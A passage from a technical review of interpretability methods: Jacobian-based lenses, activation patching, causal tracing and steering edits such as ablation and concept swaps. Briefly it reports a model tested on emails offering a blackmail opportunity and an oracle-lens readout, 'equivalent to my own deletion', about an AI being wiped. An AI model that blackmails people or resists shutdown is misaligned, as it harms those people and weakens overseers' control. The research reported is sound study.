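Belrose and colleagues published that method, the tuned lens, in 2023. It also has a matrix for each layer, plus a constant vector, but researchers train both to make the readout match the model's final prediction. Training therefore favors any information that reliably predicts the final prediction, including information that later layers have not yet used.

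One prompt from Gurnee and colleagues requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. In the J-lens readout, "color" comes first, then "Mars", then "red". On a scale where 100 is the last layer, the tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appears lower in the list, if at all. The logit lens recovers "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

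Nanda attributes the difference to what each method estimates. Regression estimates what the final layer will contain given that the model is now representing basketball, including every association the model will compute by then. A Jacobian estimates the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly, a change too small to trigger further processing, so its readout should stay closer to what the activation contains now.

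In the early layers, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens because of its constant vector, which is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix is almost the identity in these layers, and that without the constant vector its readouts are nearly the same as the logit lens's.

They also compared the three methods on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts most often on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger for foreign-language prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspellings. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing for rhymes or evoked concepts, where the next token was only a newline or a full stop. Through most of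 the network, however, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token and the J-lens was worst. Removing or swapping J-lens directions also had larger effects on the output.

### Splitting an activation into J-lens directions

A list of top-scoring tokens can contain the same concept several times, since "spider" and "spiders" have similar directions and both score highly. This is the problem with projections under superposition. To get coefficients instead, Gurnee and colleagues look for a short sum of J-lens directions that comes close to the activation:

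$$\min_{c}\;\Big\|\,h-\sum_q c_q\,v_q\Big\|\qquad \text{with all } c_q\ge 0 \text{ and at most } k \text{ of them above zero}$$

They solve this approximately with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one direction at a time and readjusts the coefficients. The J-space is the set of all vectors that such a sum can reproduce exactly. It is a union of cones, one for each choice of $k$ directions, rather than a subspace. Without the limit on $k$, the J-lens directions could typically reproduce any activation.

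A decomposition of this kind isn't unique, because the vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions. For example, with the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), the activation (2,1) can be written as (1,0) + (1,1) or as 2(1,0) + (0,1). Both sums have two terms and no negative coefficients, so the sparsity limit doesn't rule out either one. A coefficient for Texas therefore depends partly on the algorithm that found it and on which other directions are in the sum.

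To choose $k$, Gurnee and colleagues added directions until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median $k$ was about 25 in the middle layers and near zero in the first third of the model. Those 25 directions never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. The remaining variance includes a lot of syntax and bookkeeping. But a small share of variance doesn't show that the directions are unimportant. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction can have a large averaged effect while explaining arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much variance.

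The figure of 25 counts vectors, and several vectors may make up one idea. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming" and "submarine". With lists of unrelated words, the readout contained about six of the words read so far when the researchers pooled the middle layers, but only one or two at any single layer. With 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words Claude had not read yet. For this reason, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suspect that 25 overstates how many separate things the model represents.

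J-lens directions also differ a lot from the directions that come from contrasting texts. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation after "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best sum of 16 J-lens directions typically captured 6 to 7% of the resulting vector's squared length, a cosine similarity of about 0.25, but that small part accounted for most of the vector's influence on what the model reported.

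### Why output words should reveal intermediate concepts

Nanda explains why a direction tied to saying "basketball" might also be the one the model uses to reason about basketball. Many parts of the network can produce the concept and many others use it, so it is efficient for them to share one direction, much as programmers agree on a shared interface. One use of the concept is saying the word, so the direction in activation space that most increases the word's score should at least partly align with the shared direction.

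He also suggests, more speculatively, why the shared direction would lean towards the output word. Any direction would work as long as all the parts use the same one. During training, each text may reinforce a somewhat arbitrary direction, but if these directions all tilt slightly towards the word's unembedding row, the tilts add up over many texts while everything else cancels.

By the same account, the lens will miss concepts that have no token. It may also miss a concept that one circuit produces and only one other circuit reads, since these two don't need the shared direction. An average over ordinary text is a crude estimate, so some readouts will be false positives. Nanda expects these errors to cause more problems in editing than in reading. Removing an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and subtracting extra to compensate also removes more of whatever else the direction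 contains. He considers the J-lens better for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

### Cost and replication

Fitting the lens requires no labels or training. It uses only backward passes, the computation used in training to measure how an output depends on earlier activations. Each pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer, so the number of passes is the number of prompts times the length of an activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but ten were enough to outperform the logit lens and tuned lens.

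With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, on 25 texts of 128 tokens. They measured effects on the second-to-last layer and skipped the first four tokens of each text, whose activations are unusually large. A public collection of fitted lenses, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, uses the same method and lists 5,120 numbers per activation for the similar Qwen3.5-27B. Fitting a lens to that model on 25 texts requires 128,000 backward passes, which can run in batches. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, Nanda's team needed about an hour on eight H200 chips to process four texts. Each model needs fitting only once. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, notes that a fitted lens is specific to one version of a model but doesn't depend on the task.

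The Qwen lens reproduced the findings on foreign-language prompts and misspellings, but not those on rhymes and arithmetic. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. The lens also did less well on two-step factual questions, which may have been too easy to separate the intermediate concept from the answer.

In an independent test, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million). The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Using more data and skipping more of the early tokens didn't change the outcome.

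Gurnee and colleagues would expect much of this, because their J-lens is also the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. But the test included tokens up to five places ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage, and it did worse there too. Its deficit was about the same at every distance in the small model, while in the medium model it was smaller but tended to grow for tokens further ahead. The test didn't cover unspoken intermediate concepts, which the J-lens is mainly used to find, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens would find them in GPT-2. The result is still evidence against assuming that the J-lens is a better logit lens in every model.

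### Clearer readings in early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether they contain something the lens can't read. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) argues for the second explanation. The Jacobian for an early layer is computed back through nearly the entire network, and errors can build up along the way.

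Their R-lens keeps the averaging and the unembedding but changes how the backward pass treats three operations, leaving the model's own computation unchanged. It treats the divisor in each rescaling step of the residual stream as a constant, and does the same with the non-linear factor in the MLP's activation function. Where the MLP multiplies two quantities together, the R-lens assigns half the credit to each, whereas an ordinary derivative counts the full effect through each.

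In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens readout at "sushi" contains "Japan" from layer 2, while the J-lens readout contains it only from layer 14. For Michael Jordan, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. At the token "Verona", around layer 5, "Italy" ranks first with the R-lens and below 1,000th with the J-lens. The R-lens showed no improvement over the J-lens in the smallest models. In the others, the improvement increased with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

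To test whether the model uses these directions, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda removed the intermediate concept's direction on 30 two-step questions. Accuracy fell much further with R-lens directions than with J-lens or logit-lens ones on nearly all models, except for two smaller models when the edit covered only the first half of the layers. This is good evidence that early layers contain usable concepts, but weaker evidence about the striking early readouts, because the edits were at the second-to-last token of each prompt. In the sushi example, that token would be "originated", while "Japan" appeared at "sushi".

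### Concepts longer than one token

Neither lens has a direction for a concept whose name takes more than one token. "Texas" is a single token, but "North Carolina" needs at least two, and "North" also begins "North Dakota". When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens readout contained only "black", which a person has to recognise as the start of "blackmail". Many models split numbers into single digits, so twenty-two may have no direction of its own even if the model represents it as one concept.

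The concepts the lens can find therefore depend on which words and phrases happen to be single tokens in the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary contains many Chinese phrases as single tokens, and Nanda's team found that tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" appear in the readout after ambiguous lines, such as a pun or a line of verse without context. Subtracting these tokens' directions made the model less likely to recognise the pun or continue the rhyme. An English vocabulary might have no single token for the same concept.

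Some methods have a language model describe an activation in sentences instead of matching it to tokens in the vocabulary. Sentences can express far more than a list of tokens, but a fluent description may reflect common word associations rather than the activation. The description also doesn't by itself provide a direction to add or remove.

Gurnee and colleagues' own extension, the template lens, uses examples again. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the last token, subtracted the average for all other words, and corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse for longer concepts. But the template lens needs a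 few hundred runs of the model per word, someone has to choose the words beforehand, and its readouts sometimes show the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as with the tuned lens.

Concept Lens, from Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, needs much less preparation. Adding up the directions for "black" and "hole" would not be enough, since "hole black" would get the same vector. Instead, the method has the model read the whole phrase. It works in two stages:

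1. To propose candidates, it takes high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens, such as "black", and has the model complete each one into a phrase, with the original prompt as context.
2. To score a candidate, it puts the phrase into a fixed text that asks the model to remember a concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. It averages the activations over the sentence about Paris, after subtracting what is usual at each token. What remains should be mostly the remembered concept.

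This vector belongs to the layer where the researchers recorded it. To move it to another layer, they look for the vector in that layer whose effect on the final layer, according to the J-lens, is most similar to the original vector's. They then score the candidate by how similar its effect is to that of the activation under study.

Gong and colleagues checked this with 500 single-token words. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tested whether the vector built from the pieces was closest to the original word's J-lens direction. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

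| Model | Concept Lens | First piece only | Average of both pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.0 | 55.6 | 66.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 98.0 | 29.0 | 23.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.2 | 50.0 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.4 | 58.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 48.2 | 52.4 |

The model only has to reassemble these familiar words, so phrases may be harder. The main test used 2,400 prompts with an unstated intermediate phrase, such as one that describes a black hole without naming it and asks for its boundary, the event horizon. Averaged over the five models, the right phrase reached the top ten at some middle layer for 21.7% of prompts with the template lens, 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens.

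Most failures occurred because the first stage didn't propose the right phrase. When Gong and colleagues added the phrase to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. This second result is more relevant to editing, because someone who wants to replace a concept already knows its name. The researchers also used the vectors to swap concepts, which moved the models' answers towards those that fit the new concept.

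## Locating the layer and token where a concept is used

Researchers can use a direction for Texas to look for that concept at every token and layer of the Dallas prompt. To learn where the model uses the concept, they change one activation at a time and see whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

The standard method, activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in one entity. Suppose the second prompt has "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so that the correct answer is Sacramento instead of Austin. If each name is a single token, the two prompts line up token by token. The researcher then does the following:

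1. Run the Oakland prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the Dallas prompt, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the same place. The model computes everything that depends on it as usual.
3. Record the new answer, or how much the probability of "Sacramento" has risen.
4. Repeat for every layer and position.

Some results follow from the layout of the grid. Copying activations from tokens before the city changes nothing. Copying the embedding of "Oakland" turns the whole run into the Oakland run, and copying the top-layer activation at "is" must produce "Sacramento". The researcher learns from the layers in between how the influence on the answer moves from the city token to "is".

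In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) patched activations in the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. One prompt gave five examples of countries with their capitals and then asked for Russia's. When they replaced the activation at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from a matching prompt, the model answered "Tokyo" for every layer up to 21 and "Moscow" from layer 22. By layer 22, information about the country had already moved to later tokens. After this transfer, called the handoff, editing the token where the concept originated no longer changes the answer.

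A copied activation contains everything that differs between the two runs. Oakland and Dallas are in different states, but they also have different names, sizes and sports teams. Patching therefore shows where the difference between the cities matters, but testing the role of Texas requires a narrower edit.

### Causal tracing

An influential early version of this method used noise instead of a second entity. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called it causal tracing and applied it to prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". They first ran the prompt normally and saved the activations. They then ran it with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the correct answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one activation to its saved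 value. The effect of that activation is

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\ell,t} = P_{\text{restored at }\ell,t}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Averaged over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48. Activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the final layers, as they must. The new finding was the effect in the middle layers. It makes sense that this effect occurs at the subject's last token, since activations at earlier tokens can't depend on the whole name.

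Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of the MLPs and attention separately. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. In another test, they restored an activation but kept the MLP outputs above it at their noisy values. Restoring activations in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring them in higher layers still did. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

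Traces of this kind don't pinpoint a single layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once, and it uses a window of five by default, so a peak at layer 15 also reflects the layers around it. The traced layers also may not be the best place to edit the weights.

### How facts reach the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves from earlier tokens to the last token. They stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a range of layers, using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation,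 lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

By then, the activation at the subject's last token encodes much more than the answer. For example, the logit lens decodes the activation for "Iron Man" into tokens such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Nearly half of the top 50 tokens decoded at a subject's last token were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. Removing the output of ten early MLP layers at that token cut this share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

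Attention then selects the answer from this collection. In 68% of the GPT-2 queries, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token had the correct answer as its top word. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so these attention layers were not just copying the activation's top word. Some heads seem to store the fact in their weights. In 30% of these cases for GPT-2, and 39% for GPT-J, the weights of at least one head linked the subject to the answer.

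The roles of attention and MLP layers may differ between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the familiar MLP pattern in GPT and Llama models. But in a small Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token had a larger effect than restoring MLP outputs. They concluded that Qwen-based models store facts in early attention layers.

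A simpler explanation is that the model is piecing together a name of several tokens, which is how *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* explained a similar early attention effect in GPT-J. Keeping attention at its noisy values barely changed the trace in GPT-J, and Choe and colleagues saw little change from the same test in Qwen. They consider that test too weak and rely on another, in which they removed the attention outputs altogether and the model produced fewer words related to the subject. But a model that can't combine "Space" and "Needle" would produce fewer related words wherever it stores its facts.

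### Where the Dallas prompt uses Texas

Zahedi and colleagues also tested the Dallas question, with 46 prompts about US cities and 51 about cities elsewhere. They kept only the prompts that Gemma answered correctly, 25 about US cities and 30 about the others. In most of its errors, Gemma gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" for Tampa, instead of the final one.

In the US prompts, the state first appeared among the top five words of the J-lens readout at the city token at a median of layer 7. For cities elsewhere, the country first appeared there at a median of layer 15. At the last token of the US prompts, the state appeared at a median of layer 23 and the capital at layer 27. In the Dallas prompt, a researcher could therefore find Texas at both the city token and the last token.

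To find out which one the model uses, the researchers swapped concepts at one token and layer, replacing the Texas component of the activation with a stronger California component and leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows how often the model then gave the new capital.

| Edit | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token | 92% | 98% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
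| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Swapping the state at the city token worked about as often as copying the whole activation from the other city's prompt. It also worked better than swapping Dallas for Oakland, which suggests that later computation depends more on the state than on the city's name. Random edits never produced the new state's capital.

The results for cities outside the US show why the order in which concepts appear can be misleading. At the last token, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of these prompts, as it would if the model had memorised the link from city to capital. If it had, replacing the country should have had little effect, but doing so changed nearly every answer. Attention may read the country at the city token and write the capital directly at the last token. Alternatively, the swap may have been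 strong enough to override a memorised link.

Copying whole activations from the Oakland prompt showed where the answer stops depending on the activation at "Dallas" and starts depending on the one at "is". Copying the activation at "Dallas" changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the one at "is" changed it only from layer 25 on. Texas was already readable at "is" in layer 23, but replacing the whole activation there didn't change the answer, presumably because later layers could still read from "Dallas".

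From layer 25, the activation at "is" determines the answer, but swapping Texas for California there makes the model output "California" instead of "Sacramento". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city token. The successful edits at that token support this well. The failed swap at "is" is weaker evidence, because the model may represent the state there in a form that the J-lens direction doesn't capture. The model may also have already finished using the state, since "Austin" becomes readable at layer 26.

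The handoff sets an upper limit on the layers where an edit at the original token can work. It came at layer 22 for Russia and layer 25 for Dallas in the same model, so each kind of prompt needs its own measurement. A J-lens swap also has a lower limit, because the lens must already be able to read the concept at the layer being edited. When Gemma had to give the opposite of "undue", swapping in "rural" produced "urban" only at layers 18 to 20. For "comfortable", the word first entered the lens's top five at layer 23, after the handoff, and the swap never worked.

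### Early, middle and late layers

Some changes with depth appear across many prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues divided Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. On their 100-point scale of depth, the middle band runs from about 38 to 92. They compared how the J-lens directions for different tokens were arranged at each layer and found that the arrangement was similar within a band but different between bands. Four other measures changed at about the same depths:

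| Measure | Early band | Middle band | Late band |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the J-lens gives the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rises | Rises steeply |
| How far a few tokens stand out in the readout (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How long the top token persists across nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
| Share of dimensions the J-lens directions occupy | Small | Large | Larger still |

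In the middle band, the J-lens tends to show concepts that persist over several tokens, while in the late band it shows the next word. The boundaries between bands are approximate. Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 layers, which makes the changes between bands look sharper than they are, and in some models these changes are more gradual.

All these measures also depend on the J-lens, which may miss early concepts that the R-lens can find. The figure of 38 may not apply to other models. In Gemma, the J-lens found the state by layer 7 of 34, about a fifth of the way up.

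Within the middle band, the same concept can have different uses at different depths. For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the France direction at layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it at layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the naming task, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. At the earlier layers, the concept apparently helps suppress the word, so a researcher who tested only the naming task would have wrongly concluded that the concept had no use at those layers.

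### When an ambiguous word becomes one concept

Another experiment tested the boundary at 38 without relying on the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixture. At each layer, they measured how far the activation $h_\alpha$ had moved along the line from the pure B activation $h_0$ to the pure A activation $h_1$:

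$$s(\alpha)=\frac{(h_\alpha-h_0)\cdot(h_1-h_0)}{\|h_1-h_0\|^2}$$

In the early layers, this share rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a half-and-half input gave an activation about halfway between the two countries. From around layer 38 onward, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them.

An average near one half could mean that every activation was mixed or that half had settled on each country, so the researchers looked at individual trials with the most ambiguous mixtures. In early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the model, the part of the activation made up of J-lens directions had mostly settled on one country, while the rest was often still mixed. In later layers, both parts had settled.

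The change was gradual. The range of $\alpha$ over which the share rose from 10 to 90% narrowed steeply between layers 21 and 42, so activations start to settle well before the middle band begins. This may matter for editing, because later layers could amplify or cancel a small change made while a concept is still forming. The experiment mixed only input embeddings, so it doesn't directly test how later layers affect such edits.

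### Concepts that form more than once

Many studies choose a single best layer for a concept, usually the one where a probe separates the two sets of texts most clearly. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, argues that this hides how the concept forms. The study covers seven concepts, including sentiment, negation and credibility, in 35 models. For each layer, it measures the distance between the average activations of texts with and without the concept, relative to the spread within each group:

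$$S(\ell)=\frac{\|\bar h_A-\bar h_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

Here $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the two averages, and each trace is a group's variance summed over all dimensions. Velocity is how fast $S$ changes from layer to layer, and coherence is the share of all variance along one direction. A concept allocation zone is a stretch of layers around a peak in $S$, bounded by the low points on either side.

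Concepts had 2.2 zones per model on average. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the order of events in time was most separable at layers 4 and 12 of 24. The directions at two such peaks had average cosine similarities of only 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A direction found at one peak may therefore work poorly for an edit at another. It's unclear whether the peaks reflect two different representations or one that gradually rotates across layers.

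The zones are less useful for deciding where to intervene. Henry made seven predictions in advance, and the study confirmed none of them. One was that removing a concept would work best in the middle of a zone. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removal worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed, and did the least damage in late layers. The causal tests are also partly circular, since they remove the difference between the two averages and then measure how far apart the averages are. A small test on the models' predictions found no advantage for peak layers over matched controls. High separation can suggest which layers to patch, but the patching is still necessary.

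### Summaries at punctuation

A concept may be represented at tokens other than those that name or imply it. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning of their own, but they follow a complete sentence or line, so their activations can draw on all of it. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to silently count the characters in each line of a passage, the J-lens readout at the line break after a 40-character line included "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

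Broader evidence comes from their oracle lens, a model trained to describe activations from Claude Haiku 4.5 in short phrases. At most tokens, the phrases resembled the upcoming text. At full stops, line breaks and the closing tags of messages, they were often comments on the situation instead. A similar comment, "This would be equivalent to my own deletion", appeared at the timestamp of an email announcing that an AI system would be wiped. When the researchers let Haiku 4.5 continue from that point, it only completed the timestamp with text such as "2 hours ago".

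Gurnee and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to the activations themselves, because the oracle's training didn't distinguish punctuation from other tokens. These readings don't show that the model uses the summaries, since later tokens can still attend to the original words. Replacing only the activation at a full stop with one from a different passage, and then asking the model about the original passage, would test whether it relies on the full stop's activation.

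## Adding, removing, setting and swapping a concept

Once researchers have a concept direction and know which token and layer to edit, they can add a fixed amount of the concept, remove it, set it to a chosen amount or swap it for another concept. The choice matters most when the directions of two concepts overlap.

An activation with three numbers can show how these edits differ. Suppose the activation at "Dallas" is $h = (3.2, 0.4, 5)$, where the third number stands for everything other than the two concepts. The Texas direction is $(1,0,0)$ and the California direction is $(0.6,0.8,0)$. Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. The projection of $h$ is 3.2 onto Texas and 2.24 onto California, but most of the California projection comes from its direction's overlap with the Texas direction. The activation is the sum of the Texas direction with coefficient 2.9, the California direction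 with coefficient 0.5, and $(0,0,5)$.

### Adding and removing

Steering adds a multiple of a unit direction $\hat v$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat v$$

Every part of the activation at right angles to $\hat v$ stays the same. In the sum of concept directions, only one coefficient changes, but the projections onto directions that overlap with $\hat v$ change too. Adding 2 units of Texas gives $(5.2, 0.4, 5)$ and raises the California projection from 2.24 to 3.44, although the California coefficient stays at 0.5. If a later layer measures California with a dot product, it will respond as if the California coefficient had increased.

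Ablation subtracts the projection:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

For Texas, this gives $(0, 0.4, 5)$. A probe along the Texas direction now reads zero, and the components perpendicular to that direction are unchanged. But the edit removed 3.2 units of Texas when the activation contained only 2.9, because the projection onto the Texas direction also includes part of the California component. The Texas coefficient is now −0.3, and the California projection has dropped to 0.32.

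Subtracting the Texas direction multiplied by its coefficient instead gives $(0.3, 0.4, 5)$, which is the California component plus the rest. The Texas probe still reads 0.3 because the California and Texas directions overlap. Ablation is therefore suited to testing whether the model needs anything along the Texas direction. Subtracting the scaled direction changes the California component less, but it requires choosing which other directions to include in the sum.

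### Setting the projection

Ablation is a special case of an edit that sets the projection to a target value $\tau$:

$$h' = h + (\tau - h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Setting a concept also leaves the part of the activation orthogonal to $\hat v$ unchanged. Activations that start with different amounts of the concept all end up with the same projection onto $\hat v$. Repeating the edit has no further effect, whereas repeating an addition doubles the shift.

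A target of zero may not match ordinary text without the concept, since the bias and other concepts also contribute to the projection. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, take the target from the contrasting texts that supplied the direction. If $\bar a$ is the average activation with the trait and $\bar b$ the average without it, then

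$$\tau(\alpha) = \hat v\cdot\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\bar a + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\bar b\right)$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the activation the projection typical of texts with the concept, and setting it to −1 gives the projection typical of texts without it. In the earlier difference-of-means example, the averages $(5,2,2)$ and $(2,0,2)$ have projections of about 5.3 and 1.7 onto the direction between them. Ablating that direction would set an activation's projection to 0, well below the average for texts without the concept.

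Ogasawara and colleagues call this parameterised steering. In Llama 2 7B Chat, using it to edit one trait at a time changed the model's answers about as well as addition did, though addition reached more extreme scores for a few traits. For a single trait, its main advantage is that the parameter sets where the activation ends up rather than how far it moves.

### Rotating towards a concept

All three edits so far can change the length of the activation. Some researchers prefer to rotate the activation towards the concept and keep its length fixed, on the theory that concepts depend on direction alone and that unusual lengths disrupt the model. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, write the edit as

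$$h' = r\left(\gamma\,\hat v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;\hat w\right)$$

Here $r$ is the length of $h$, $\gamma$ is the desired cosine similarity with the concept direction $\hat v$, and $\hat w$ is the unit vector along the component of $h$ perpendicular to $\hat v$. A variant rotates every activation by the same angle, so the final cosine similarity varies from token to token.

Rotation keeps an activation's length but changes the part at right angles to the concept. The toy activation has a length of 5.95 and a cosine of 0.38 with California. Rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 raises its California projection from 2.24 to 4.16 and shrinks the part at right angles from 5.51 to 4.25, a loss of 23%. Adding California until the cosine reaches 0.7 would leave that part at 5.51 but make the activation 30% longer.

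### Swapping two concepts

To replace Texas with California, an edit has to lower one amount and raise the other. The swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges their coefficients. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $V = [v_{\mathrm{old}}\;\,v_{\mathrm{new}}]$ and look for the coefficients $c$ that bring $Vc$ as close as possible to $h$. Setting the derivative of $\|h-Vc\|^2$ to zero gives

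$$V^{\top}V\,c = V^{\top}h \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = (V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}h = V^{\dagger}h$$

The matrix $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The entries of $V^{\top}h$ are the two projections, and $V^{\top}V$ records how much the directions overlap, so multiplying by its inverse corrects the projections for the overlap. For the toy activation,

$$c = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0.6&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}3.2\\2.24\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.64}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.6\\-0.6&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3.2\\2.24\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.9\\0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

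The edit is then

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The new activation is $0.5\,(1,0,0) + 2.9\,(0.6,0.8,0) + (0,0,5) = (2.24, 2.32, 5)$. Anything at right angles to both directions stays the same, here the third number. Because both directions have length one, the activation also keeps its length, and the two projections trade places along with the coefficients.

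Zahedi and colleagues use a simpler swap that needs only dot products:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat d_{\mathrm{old}})\,\hat d_{\mathrm{old}} + s\,|h\cdot\hat d_{\mathrm{old}}|\,\hat d_{\mathrm{new}}$$

A swap ablates the old concept and adds $s$ times the removed amount along the new direction. It uses the absolute value of that amount, so the edit adds the new concept even when the old projection is negative. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions does not change. At strength $s=1$, the swap removes 3.2 units of Texas, which leaves $(0, 0.4, 5)$, and then adds $3.2\,(0.6,0.8,0)$ to give $(1.92, 2.96, 5)$.

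| | Activation | Texas coefficient | California coefficient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (3.2, 0.4, 5) | 2.9 | 0.5 | 5.95 |
| Exchanging coefficients | (2.24, 2.32, 5) | 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.95 |
| Dot-product swap, $s=1$ | (1.92, 2.96, 5) | −0.3 | 3.7 | 6.12 |

The dot-product swap leaves 0.8 less Texas and 0.8 more California than the exchange does. Of this difference, 0.3 comes from the overlap, which causes 0.5 units of California to be measured as 0.3 units of Texas. The dot-product swap therefore removes 0.3 too much Texas and adds 0.3 too much California. The other 0.5 comes from the original California, which the exchange turns into Texas, whereas the dot-product swap leaves it in place and adds to it. At strength 1, the two methods agree if the activation initially contains some of the old concept and none of the new one, however much the directions overlap.

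Researchers often make a swap stronger than an even exchange. Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the coefficient swap, tested it on 192 replacements of one country, month, animal or number word with another. The model's top answer fitted the new concept in 76 cases with an even exchange and in 101 when they doubled the change. Zahedi and colleagues used a strength of 2 or 4. The two groups studied different models and prompts, so we can't tell from their success rates which swap works better.

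### Which direction suits which edit

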